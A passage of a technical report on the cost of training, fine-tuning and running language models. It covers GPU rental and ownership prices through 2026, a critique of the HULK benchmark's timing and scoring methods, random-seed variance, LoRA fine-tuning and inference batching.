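| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B | 9 billion | 200 billion | 1,350 | 225% |

The figures in the last row can't be right, because training a model of that size on 200 billion tokens would take about 9,800 hours at the speed of the larger SEA-LION model. The 1,350 hours listed probably cover only a later stage of fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, the full run would cost nearly $20,000 instead of $2,700.

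The other SEA-LION row is plausible, and it shows how much a developer can save by starting from someone else's model. At $2 an hour, its 76,160 hours would cost about $152,000, compared with about $12 million for training Apertus from scratch.

Some entries can't be checked. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 per hour, but the list doesn't include its token count.

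### Renting and owning

Most companies that train the largest models own their chips or have private rental deals, so a public hourly price may have little to do with what they pay. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost to an owner instead. Their hardware formula charges a training run for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

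hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value because newer ones offer more performance per dollar. After a year, a chip keeps about 72% of its value. The value per chip includes a share of the server and the network. Where Cottier and colleagues knew only the price of a bare chip, they multiplied it by 1.64 for the server and by 1.23 for the network, which roughly doubles it.

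The cost of electricity is calculated separately, using the chip's rated power, the average share of that power it draws, the data centre's overhead for cooling and the local electricity price.

If each of DeepSeek's GPUs, with its share of the surrounding equipment, was worth $40,000, it would lose $1.47 in value per hour. Electricity for a 700-watt chip at full power, with 20% overhead and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, would add 8 cents per hour. The whole training run would then cost about $4.3 million, compared with $5.6 million if the GPUs were rented at $2 per hour each. But an owner would first have to spend about $82 million on the 2,048 GPUs.

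The gap between these two amounts is just as wide for real models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run used $40 million of hardware and energy, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy.

Their estimates from cloud prices were on average about twice as high as those from ownership. They prefer the ownership estimates for the largest models. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of the paper, explains that cloud prices overstate the cost for developers with their own hardware. This is right, but the ownership estimates are probably somewhat too low. They leave out the costs of the building, maintenance and data-centre staff, which a cloud provider has to recover through its prices. They also count the cost of the chips only for the hours a training run uses. If a company's chips are idle half the time, each useful hour costs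 it about twice as much in lost value.

The two methods agree much better on growth. For models that were among the ten largest by computation when they came out, the cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 by the ownership method (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5-fold by cloud prices. Extrapolating from models published up to the end of 2023, Cottier and colleagues projected a run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

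In the average final run, the accelerator chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), including staff and the experiments before the final run. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

The staff share is the least reliable of these numbers. For three of the four models, Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in the model's paper and assumed that each typically spent 20% of a full-time job on the model, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. Even at the low end, staff costs are too large to ignore, and HULK's prices and DeepSeek's $5.6 million both exclude them.

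An ownership rate can also be useful for small jobs. In *The Price of Reasoning*, Jungo and An (2026) used a rate of $0.79 an hour, covering depreciation, power and maintenance, to calculate the cost of fine-tuning translation models. Their most expensive training run cost $12.56, or about 16 hours at that rate. They call the rate a reasonable approximation and do not tie it to a particular chip, so it is hard to compare with a rental quote.

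### On-demand, spot and reserved

A customer who rents can choose between three terms. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Spot customers rent spare, interruptible machines, such as Google's preemptible TPUs, at a discount. Reserved customers commit to months or years, often paying part of the price up front.

Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, compares prices that providers posted up to November 2026. For GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, spot prices were about 46% below on-demand prices from the same provider. Interruptions would have to add roughly 85% to a job's GPU-hours to cancel out that discount, so spot machines suit training runs that regularly save their progress. The median price of an H100 was $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved, but these medians come from different sets of providers, so the gap between them does not measure the discount for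 reserving.

Companies rarely pay on-demand prices for large training runs. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, contracts account for most of the rental market by value. AI laboratories dominate the four- to five-year contracts, which can cover tens of thousands of GPUs. Contract prices are negotiated privately. On-demand prices follow the market poorly because providers leave them unchanged for long periods and run out of machines, rather than raise prices, when demand rises.

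Some products do not fit these categories, such as the prepaid blocks of time that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells on machines with eight H100s. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists such a machine at $47.757 an hour, or $5.97 per GPU. Charging the full machine price for every GPU, the same mistake that inflated the price of XLNet, would overstate this cost by a factor of eight.

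### How prices moved in 2025 and 2026

H100 rental prices had been falling for most of the time since 2023. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows one-year contracts falling from $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. Many people in the industry expected prices to fall further as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, came into use.

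Instead, the price rose almost 40%, from a midpoint of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand H100s cost $2.20–3.00 in January and were sold out from February. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to demand from AI agents and from image and video generators, and to a steep rise in memory prices, which made new servers more expensive.

The hourly price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose much faster. Tunguz (2026) cites an index from the market-data company Ornn that went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that the Ornn price was $8.92 by early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis's index for the same chip rose from $5.52 to $6.62 over those three months, which left Ornn's price 35% higher.

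There is also some evidence that the chip rental market is turning. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in late 2026. Ornn's head of markets told reporters that on-demand prices had dipped slightly when the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, but called the dip a one-off. The price indexes show no lasting fall so far.

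The prices AI companies charge their customers are no guide to the cost of training. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that token prices fell in 2026, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war, while GPU rents rose.

### One training run at many prices

Estimates of H100 rental prices depend on whether they use actual or advertised prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

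The table below applies some of these prices to DeepSeek-V3's 2,788,000 hours, as if DeepSeek had rented H100s:

| Price basis | Date | Per GPU-hour | DeepSeek-V3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | $4.7 million | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | $6.6 million | SemiAnalysis |
| Actual transactions | October 2026 | $2.74 | $7.6 million | EconoTimes |
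| Median advertised price | October 2026 | $3.53 | $9.8 million | EconoTimes |
| Median on-demand price | November 2026 | $3.92 | $10.9 million | Sarı |
| Prepaid block on AWS | October 2026 | $5.97 | $16.6 million | IntuitionLabs |

The highest estimate is 3.5 times the lowest, although the amount of computation is the same.

Researchers estimate these costs in very different ways. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) prices 2,020 GPU-hours at an assumed $2.00 each. It counts only the hours when the GPUs were running jobs, although someone who rents a machine for a month also pays for its idle hours.

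In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a price about seven times as high. They estimate that testing 25,600 proposed changes to a language model, at 45 B200-hours each, would take 1,152,000 B200-hours and cost over $16 million. That is about $14 an hour, the same price SemiAnalysis reported for B200 spot machines on AWS early in the year. At Sarı's median of $7.99, the tests would cost $9.2 million. The higher price strengthens the case for their method, which predicts most of the results instead of running the tests, but even $9.2 million would be far too much for most research groups.

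### Why a dearer chip can make a job cheaper

In the cost formula, price appears above the line and speed below it. If one chip costs twice as much per hour as another but does three times as much work, the job costs a third less. Here are Sarı's median on-demand prices for November 2026 with Nvidia's 16-bit peak speeds. The last column is the cost of 10²¹ operations at a utilisation of 35%:

| GPU | Price per hour | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Cost of 10²¹ operations |
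|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $0.99 | 125 | $6,290 |
| A100 | $1.94 | 312 | $4,930 |
| H100 | $3.92 | 989 | $3,150 |
| H200 | $4.61 | 989 | $3,700 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 2,250 | $2,820 |

The V100, the GPU in HULK's price table, now rents for about a third of the $3.06 per hour that HULK used. It has the lowest hourly price of the chips compared here, but a full training run on it would cost the most. The B200 costs eight times as much per hour but would complete the same run for less than half the total cost.

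The H200 is an exception, because it has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. It costs less than the H100 for the same training run only if the memory raises utilisation by about 18%, for example from 35% to 41%. The H100 could also be cheaper than the B200, because a faster chip needs data faster and may reach a smaller share of its peak speed. This would happen if the B200 reached less than 31% of its peak while the H100 still reached 35%.

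Prices can also reverse the order. AWS charges $14 for a B200, 2.3 times the $5.97 it charges for an H100. That is slightly more than the ratio of their peak speeds, so training on the H100 would cost a few per cent less. SemiAnalysis likewise found that H100s could still be the best value for training in early 2026, even though computation generally cost much less on Blackwell chips.

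## Timed fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning BERT takes minutes or hours on a single GPU, so researchers can time it instead of estimating it. Zhou and colleagues timed eight models: the base and large versions of BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa-Large ranks first by a wide margin in their benchmark, HULK, but most of that margin comes from how HULK combines the times.

### The experiment

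Every run used one RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card that Nvidia sold mainly for gaming. For each model, Zhou and colleagues searched through combinations of settings, such as the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), for the one that reached the cut-off fastest. They checked the model on the development examples every few steps and stopped the clock when it reached an F1 of 91 on CoNLL-2003, 90% accuracy on SST-2 or 85% on MNLI. If a model had not got there after five passes through the training examples, they recorded no time. The times below are in seconds:

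| Model | CoNLL-2003 | SST-2 | MNLI | HULK's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 43 | 207 | not reached | 2.53 |
| BERT-Large | 90 | 92 | 9,107 | 3.00 |
| XLNet-Base | 67 | 102 | 7,705 | 3.42 |
| XLNet-Large | 243 | 367 | 940 | 10.31 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 71 | 38 | 1,275 (printed as 275) | 10.82 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 155 | 58 | 397 | 25.11 |
| ALBERT-Base | 341 | 2,768 | not reached | 0.29 |
| ALBERT-Large | 845 | 3,708 | not reached | 0.13 |

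Both versions of the paper give RoBERTa-Base's MNLI time as 274.87 seconds, which is almost certainly a misprint for 1,274.87. The paper lists RoBERTa-Base's MNLI score, which is BERT-Large's time divided by RoBERTa-Base's, as 7.14. Dividing BERT-Large's 9,106.72 seconds by 7.14 gives about 1,275 seconds. A time of 274.87 seconds would raise RoBERTa-Base's overall score from 10.82 to 36.81 and put it in first place.

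Zhou and colleagues report no fine-tuning costs in dollars. On a single type of GPU, HULK's rankings by time and by cost are identical because cost is proportional to time. At HULK's V100 price of $3.06 an hour, the 21 recorded runs would cost about $24 in total, and the slowest, BERT-Large on MNLI, would cost $7.74. By HULK's estimate, pre-training BERT-Large cost $6,912, nearly 900 times as much as that run. The true ratio is probably higher, because a V100 is faster than the card used in the experiment.

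### Why some models were slow

According to Zhou and colleagues, the smaller model in a family tends to reach the cut-off a bit faster on CoNLL-2003 and SST-2. This is true of seven of the eight pairs in their table. The exception is BERT, the family they give as their example, on SST-2, where BERT-Base took more than twice as long as BERT-Large. In HULK's inference tests, BERT-Large takes about three times as long per sentence as BERT-Base. If that ratio also holds in training, BERT-Large reached 90% after about a seventh as many examples as BERT-Base. Both models score around 93% when fully trained, so there is no obvious reason for such a gap. Chance or a poor choice of settings for BERT-Base could explain it.

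On MNLI, the large models were faster to fine-tune than the base models. RoBERTa-Large was 3.2 times as fast as RoBERTa-Base, and XLNet-Large was 8.2 times as fast as XLNet-Base. Zhou and colleagues think the large models' greater capacity helped because the task is difficult and has many training examples. The difficulty is a plausible reason, but the number of examples is not, because RoBERTa-Large can only have used a fraction of them.

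Wang and colleagues, who measured BERT's energy use, also timed BERT-Base on an RTX 8000, which is closely related to HULK's card. Fine-tuning on MNLI took 6,700 seconds, and their energy figures per example imply that this covered three passes through the training data. At that speed, BERT-Base would process 18% of the training examples in 397 seconds. RoBERTa-Large is about three times slower per example, so it probably processed only 5% or 6% of them. Different software settings could change this estimate by a factor of two or three, but RoBERTa-Large would still have reached the cut-off well before the end of its first pass.

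The time a model needs to reach the cut-off seems to depend mostly on how far its final accuracy lies above it. Published accuracies on MNLI are 81.6% for ALBERT-Base, 83.5% for ALBERT-Large and 84.4% for BERT-Base, and none of the three reached the 85% cut-off in HULK's tests. BERT-Large, at 86.6%, needed two and a half hours, while RoBERTa-Large, at 90.2%, needed less than seven minutes. A model that will end up at 90% passes 85% early, while its accuracy is still climbing steeply, whereas one that will end up at 86.6% gets there only near the end of training.

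HULK's explanation for ALBERT's slowness does not fit its own data. The paper says that ALBERT's large hidden size (the width of its layers) requires more matrix computation. That is true of the two biggest ALBERT models, whose layers are 2,048 and 4,096 wide, but the two models tested have widths of 768 and 1,024, the same as BERT-Base and BERT-Large. In HULK's inference tests, ALBERT-Base took 2.68 milliseconds per SST-2 sentence and BERT-Base took 2.70.

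ALBERT-Base nevertheless needed 13 times as long as BERT-Base to reach 90% on SST-2, and ALBERT-Large needed 40 times as long as BERT-Large. If ALBERT and BERT need the same amount of computation for each example, ALBERT must have needed many more steps. This agrees with the paper's second suggestion, that sharing one set of weights between all layers makes a model harder to fine-tune. The 90% cut-off was also close to ALBERT-Base's limit, since its published accuracy on SST-2 is 90.3%.

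At the speed that Wang and colleagues measured for BERT-Base, five passes through SST-2 would take about 16 minutes, but ALBERT-Base took 46. Very small batches would explain the difference, because they need more steps per pass and leave much of the GPU idle. Frequent checks on the development examples would also explain it, if the clock kept running during them. The HULK papers don't report the batch sizes or the number of steps, so readers can't check these explanations.

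In the 2020 preprint, Zhou and colleagues hedged these explanations with "probably" and "possibly". They dropped both words in the final version, although the fine-tuning results had not changed.

### Adding up the ratios

RoBERTa-Large's three ratios add up as follows:

90.26 ÷ 155.43 + 92.45 ÷ 57.65 + 9,106.72 ÷ 397.12 = 0.58 + 1.60 + 22.93 = 25.11

More than 90% of this comes from MNLI. BERT-Large, the reference model, was very slow on that task, so any model that did well there got a very high ratio. XLNet-Large took 2.7 times as long as BERT-Large on CoNLL-2003 and 4.0 times as long on SST-2, but its MNLI ratio of 9.69 was enough for third place.

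A different reference model gives a different ranking. The table below shows the scores recalculated with RoBERTa-Large as the reference, along with the results of two other ways of combining the times. The calculations use a fine-tuning time of 1,274.87 seconds for RoBERTa-Base on MNLI.

| Model | Sum of ratios, BERT-Large as reference | Sum of ratios, RoBERTa-Large as reference | Geometric mean, BERT-Large as reference | Total time (seconds) |
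|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 25.11 | 3.00 | 2.77 | 610 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 10.82 | 4.01 | 2.80 | 1,384 |
| XLNet-Large | 10.31 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 1,550 |
| XLNet-Base | 3.42 | 2.93 | 1.13 | 7,874 |
| BERT-Large | 3.00 | 2.39 | 1.00 | 9,289 |
| BERT-Base | 2.53 | 3.86 | – | – |
| ALBERT-Base | 0.29 | 0.48 | – | – |
| ALBERT-Large | 0.13 | 0.20 | – | – |

RoBERTa-Base has the highest score, 4.01, compared with 3.00 for RoBERTa-Large, the reference model. BERT-Base is second at 3.86, even though it never reached the cut-off on MNLI. In HULK, a failed task adds nothing to the score, but a fast time on another task can more than make up for it.

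The ranking changes because the weight of each task depends on the reference model. Switching from BERT-Large to RoBERTa-Large multiplies every model's CoNLL-2003 ratio by 1.72, every SST-2 ratio by 0.62 and every MNLI ratio by 0.044. MNLI's weight relative to CoNLL-2003 therefore falls by a factor of almost 40. Both sets of weights result from how slow the reference model was on each task rather than from a deliberate choice.

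A geometric mean avoids this problem. It multiplies the three ratios and takes the cube root, so changing the reference scales every model's result by the same factor and keeps the models in the same order. By this measure, the two RoBERTa models are nearly equal. RoBERTa-Base is 2.2 times faster than RoBERTa-Large on CoNLL-2003 and 1.5 times faster on SST-2, a combined factor of 3.3. RoBERTa-Large is 3.2 times faster on MNLI, which almost cancels this out.

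HULK's ratios are speeds measured relative to BERT-Large, and adding up speeds can make a system that takes longer overall look faster. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) gives an example in which one computer runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and another runs each of them in 20. The first computer's average speed is ten times higher, but it takes 1,001 seconds to finish both programs, while the other takes 40.

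Smith recommended adding up the raw times before comparing the total with a reference machine's. He accepted that the geometric mean gives the same ranking whatever the reference, but called it "consistently wrong" because it is not proportional to the time actually spent. RoBERTa-Base takes 2.3 times as long in total as RoBERTa-Large. However, MNLI, the largest dataset, accounts for 98% of BERT-Large's total, so a ranking by total time depends almost entirely on that dataset.

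Nematallah (2026) argues in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* that the right average depends on what the user wants to minimise. Total time is the right measure for someone who will run all the tasks, because a second saved on any of them is worth the same. If the tasks are only examples, and long ones matter no more than short ones, equal percentage changes should count equally, so the geometric mean is the right measure.

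Nematallah advises against taking the arithmetic mean of ratios to a baseline. HULK's score is three times such a mean. The choice of baseline can change the ranking, and the arithmetic mean does not dampen extreme values. For example, making one of two programs ten times faster raises the mean as much as making both 5.5 times faster.

HULK's tasks are examples in this sense. Zhou and colleagues included several because a company's own task may resemble none of the standard ones. The geometric mean therefore suits HULK's purpose better than a total, and the fairest reading of the data is that the two RoBERTa models tie. However, a failed task has a ratio of zero, which makes the whole geometric mean zero, so the three models that failed MNLI are better listed separately.

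Another option is to let users choose the weights. *Dynaboard*, by Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, describes a 2021 platform that runs submitted models itself and measures their accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. It converts these into common units by estimating how much of each users would give up for one more point of accuracy. By default accuracy gets half the weight, but users can change the weights and see the ranking update. The platform measures speed at inference, but user-chosen weights would also work for HULK's fine-tuning times, since a different model was fastest on each task: BERT-Base on CoNLL-2003, RoBERTa-Base on SST-2 and RoBERTa-Large on MNLI.

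### Where to stop the clock

A model's measured time also depends on the cut-off score. Zhou and colleagues set theirs after looking at the best published scores. They argue for a cut-off below the best because some tasks have a "sweet point", where a model gets close to its final performance after relatively little training. They add that a "wise choice" would be the score of an older type of network, such as a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions.

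The SST-2 cut-off fits that suggestion, but the MNLI cut-off doesn't. A BiLSTM with pre-trained word representations had scored 90.4% on SST-2's test data and about 76% on MNLI's, which is about nine points below the 85% MNLI cut-off. With a cut-off of 76%, all eight models would almost certainly have passed, and BERT-Large would probably not have been so slow.

The CoNLL-2003 cut-off, an F1 of 91, is too low for a different reason. HULK stops timing when a model reaches 91 on the development data, which are easier than the test data. The best published F1 it lists, 93.5, must be a test score, so the cut-off looks more demanding than it is. A fully fine-tuned BERT-Base reaches 92.4 on the test data and 96.4 on the development data. Even a small network that uses only BERT's input embeddings and none of its twelve layers reaches 91.0 on the development data. BERT-Base's 43 seconds is therefore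 the time it takes to produce a fairly poor model.

Most users train for longer than HULK did. Wang and colleagues used typical settings for BERT-Base and let each run finish:

| Dataset | HULK, time to cut-off | Wang and colleagues, full run |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 43 seconds | 149 seconds |
| SST-2 | 207 seconds | 587 seconds |
| MNLI | not reached | 6,700 seconds |

A full run took about three times as long as HULK's time on the two tasks where BERT-Base passed, though the cards differ slightly. The full runs are the better guide for a company budgeting for a finished model.

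### Random seeds and the search for settings

HULK times each model once per task. But fine-tuning involves chance, because the software fills the new final layer with random numbers and shuffles the training examples. A number called the random seed determines both.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco et al., 2020) fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times on four datasets, changing only the random seeds. On the three small datasets, which have 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, some runs did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. The standard deviation of scores on these datasets was 6 to 10 points, compared with 0.28 points on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples.

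Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern for RoBERTa-Large, using five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on a large set of paired questions to 18 points on a small entailment dataset. (They call this figure the variance, but their formula is for the standard deviation.) Larger datasets did not always reduce it, and on MultiRC, a fairly large reading-comprehension dataset, it was 12 points. They conclude that results from a single seed are unreliable.

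The final scores on HULK's datasets are probably fairly stable, because even the smallest dataset has 14,041 training examples, but the times may be less stable. On SST-2, a standard deviation of 0.28 points is two or three of the 872 development sentences, and ALBERT-Base's published accuracy is above the cut-off by about the same amount. Another run might have missed the cut-off altogether or passed it much earlier. HULK's rule adds to the effect of luck because timing stops when a model first reaches the cut-off, even if the model would have dropped below it at the next check.

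Neither study measured how much the time to target varies between random seeds. Chance could easily explain XLNet-Base's 10% disadvantage to BERT-Large on SST-2, but surely not RoBERTa-Large's 23-fold advantage over BERT-Large on MNLI.

HULK also leaves out the cost of finding the fastest settings. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many combinations they tried. BERT's developers tried four learning rates for each task. Four runs of BERT-Large on MNLI, each as long as the fastest, would take ten hours instead of two and a half, and the actual search would take longer because the other three runs are slower. Someone with a new dataset has to pay for this search or accept standard settings and a slower run. Reporting only the fastest of several runs also makes the published time shorter than a typical one.

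It is hard to put a single price on fine-tuning because repeating runs can improve the result. Dodge and colleagues got BERT-Large to 77.3% on RTE, a small entailment dataset, by keeping the best of 625 runs, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. The best score was still rising slowly after hundreds of runs. The researchers recommend checking each run often and stopping the least promising ones early, which gave better results for the same amount of computation.

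### Predicting the cost of a run

The number of training examples predicts fine-tuning time poorly. MNLI has 5.8 times as many examples as SST-2, but Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-Base on it took 11 times as long. Software pads every sentence in a batch to the length of the longest, and the GPU processes the padding too. The median SST-2 sentence has 10 tokens, but the average SST-2 batch is padded to 40 and the average MNLI batch to 90. Multiplying each dataset's number of examples by its average padded length gives a ratio of 13, much closer to the measured 11. Wang and colleagues found that the number of tokens, including padding, also predicts energy use well.

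Pre-training BERT-Base used as much energy as 392 fine-tuning runs on MNLI, 17,886 on CoNLL-2003 or 45,109 on RTE. The ratio therefore depends on the task, and with small datasets it takes tens of thousands of fine-tuning runs to match the energy used in pre-training.

A smaller model can use less energy per fine-tuning run, but creating it also takes energy. Wang and colleagues estimate that DistilBERT saves as much energy as its creation used after 86 fine-tuning runs on a task like MNLI. Their own measurements imply about 411 runs, since creating the model took 187.74 kilowatt-hours and each MNLI run saved 0.457. They note that the main reason to make such a model is more efficient inference.

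### Larger models and low-rank adapters

Models with billions of parameters need so much memory that adjusting all of them is impractical on a single small GPU. Many developers now train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead, and MLPerf, an industry benchmark, uses them in its own timed fine-tuning test. The method leaves each original matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

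W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here r is the rank, which sets the size of the two matrices, and α is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Since the original weights never change, the software can also store them with four bits each. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes up about 4 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits.

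The saving in time is much smaller than the saving in memory. Every token still has to pass through the whole model, and the training program still has to trace errors back through all the layers. It only skips calculating adjustments to the original weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training.

In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) trained adapters for four models on one Tesla T4, a modest data-centre GPU with 16 GB of memory. The models had to identify which of six faults was present in recordings from a simulated petrol engine.

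| Model | Parameters | Seconds per pass | Total minutes | Correct out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 386 | 32 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 539 | 54 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 349 | 111 | 31 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 919 | 77 | 4 |

Llama took the least time per pass through the training data but the most time overall. Its total was 3.4 times as long as Gemma's, and it got the same number of recordings right. The paper's settings table lists two passes for Llama, but a total of 111 minutes at 349 seconds per pass works out to 19 passes, and the text also mentions a maximum of 19. With only two passes, Llama would have finished in 12 minutes, faster than any other model.

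Llama's low cost per pass doesn't show that the model is efficient, because Abboush and colleagues limited its inputs to 128 tokens and the other models' inputs to between 640 and 1,024. They also used different adapter ranks and batch sizes, so the table compares four set-ups rather than four models. With only 38 test recordings, the difference between 31 and 29 correct answers means little. Mistral's result is clearer, since the model did no better than guessing after more than an hour of training. A project's total would have to include that time, but a measure like HULK's records no time for a model that fails.

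Some fine-tuning jobs are much bigger. In *AlienLM*, Kim and Kang (2026) trained models to read and write a scrambled version of ordinary text, so that users could hide their messages from the company running the model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on four A100s. Those 48 GPU-hours would cost $93 at $1.94 per GPU-hour, the median on-demand price in Sarı's index for November 2026. Kim and Kang estimate that a commercial fine-tuning service would charge a few hundred dollars for the same job, which may be several times the cost of renting the GPUs directly.

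## Timed inference experiments

Zhou and colleagues also timed HULK's eight fine-tuned models at inference, on the same RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The times below are in milliseconds per example, averaged over a thousand examples:

| Model | Parameters | CoNLL-2003 | SST-2 | MNLI | HULK's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 108 million | 2.68 | 2.70 | 2.67 | 9.50 |
| BERT-Large | 334 million | 8.51 | 8.46 | 8.53 | 3.00 |
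| XLNet-Base | 117 million | 5.16 | 5.01 | 5.10 | 5.01 |
| XLNet-Large | 361 million | 14.84 | 14.69 | 15.27 | 1.71 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 2.65 | 2.68 | 2.70 | 9.53 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 356 million | 8.35 | 8.36 | 8.70 | 3.01 |
| ALBERT-Base | 12 million | 2.65 | 2.68 | 2.72 | 9.51 |
| ALBERT-Large | 18 million | 8.49 | 8.44 | 8.78 | 2.97 |

The inference ranking is very different from the fine-tuning ranking. RoBERTa-Large's score drops from 25.11 to 3.01, and ALBERT-Base's rises from 0.29 to 9.51. The inference scores are less arbitrary because each model takes about the same time on every task, so the choice of reference model hardly matters. But they don't account for accuracy, so BERT-Base and both ALBERT models get full credit for their speed on MNLI even though none of them reached the 85% cut-off.

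HULK gives no dollar figures for inference. At its V100 price of $3.06 an hour, a million sentences would cost about $2.30 with BERT-Base and just under $13 with XLNet-Large.

The task makes surprisingly little difference to inference time. MNLI examples contain two sentences, and the average MNLI batch in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs was more than twice as long as the average SST-2 batch. Zhou and colleagues probably padded every input to the same length, which would make a ten-word film review take as long as a pair of sentences.

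The HULK papers don't give that length. If it was 128 tokens, a common choice at the time, BERT-Base needed about 22 billion operations per example. At 2.7 milliseconds per example, that is 8 trillion operations per second, or 60% of the card's peak speed for 32-bit numbers. A GPU rarely reaches that speed when it processes one short input at a time, so the team may have run the examples in batches and divided the total time by the number of examples. In that case, a user who sent a single sentence would have waited longer than the time in the table.

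### Parameters and arithmetic

ALBERT-Base has a ninth of BERT-Base's parameters but takes the same time to run inference. Both models have twelve layers of about 7.1 million weights each. BERT-Base stores separate weights for each layer, about 85 million in all, while ALBERT-Base stores one set and uses it in all twelve layers. Both models therefore perform the same number of multiplications per token, about 85 million.

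Most of the other parameters are in the table that turns each of the 30,000 vocabulary entries into numbers. BERT-Base uses 768 numbers per entry, or 23 million parameters, and ALBERT-Base uses 128, or 3.8 million. The software only copies one row of the table for each token, so a smaller table saves almost no arithmetic either.

ALBERT saves memory, which matters on a phone. At four bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 48 megabytes, compared with 432 for BERT-Base. But sharing weights across layers probably didn't reduce the traffic between memory and processor on the GPU used in HULK. One layer's weights take up 28 megabytes and the GPU's on-chip cache holds about 5.5, so the GPU had to fetch the same weights again for each layer.

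XLNet-Base has only 8% more parameters than BERT-Base but takes 1.9 times as long for inference, because its layers do extra calculations on the distances between tokens.

### What a time per example leaves out

Average time per example is enough to compare models on one card, but a poor basis for a budget. Companies usually run requests in batches, because a single sentence leaves many of a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units idle and the GPU must read all the weights from memory however many sentences it processes. Suppose one request takes 10 milliseconds alone and a batch of 32 takes 80. Batching then raises throughput from 100 to 400 requests a second, so each request costs a quarter as much. Latency rises to at least 80 milliseconds, and more if the first request has to wait for the batch to fill.

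Longer inputs also cost more to process. Increasing the input from 128 to 512 tokens, BERT's maximum, multiplies BERT-Base's arithmetic by about 4.3, slightly more than the fourfold increase in length.

Idle time can matter more than either. If a review site sends BERT-Base one review a second, the GPU works for 2.7 milliseconds of each second and is idle for the other 997. The site still pays $3.06 for the hour, which comes to $850 per million reviews instead of the $2.30 it would pay if the GPU were always busy.

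*Efficiency Pentathlon* dealt with several of these problems in 2023. Entrants sent their code and model to the organisers' server, which had two RTX 8000 GPUs and ran one job at a time, so nothing else competed for the machine. The organisers started the clock once the model was in memory. They tested each model with four patterns of requests:

| Pattern | What the model receives | Real use it imitates |
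|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One request at a time | An assistant on a phone |
| Fixed batching | Batches of a size the entrant chooses | A typical research experiment |
| Poisson batching | Batches whose size varies randomly around an average | An online service |
| Offline | All the requests at once, in a file | Translating a whole book |

In the offline pattern, a program can sort the inputs by length to waste less computation on padding. Poisson batching varies the batch size but doesn't make requests wait in a queue for a batch, so it reproduces only part of the behavior of a busy online service.

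The first tests compared two German-to-English translation models, OPUS with 74 million parameters and WMT19-Meta with 314 million. WMT19-Meta translated much better. When handling one request at a time, it was about as fast as OPUS and used a similar amount of energy. Offline, with batches as large as the GPU could hold, OPUS had higher throughput. This is probably because a single sentence leaves most of the GPU idle with either model, so the larger model's extra arithmetic adds little time until the batches are big. The better choice could therefore depend on whether the model will handle single requests, as on a phone, or large batches, as when translating an archive.

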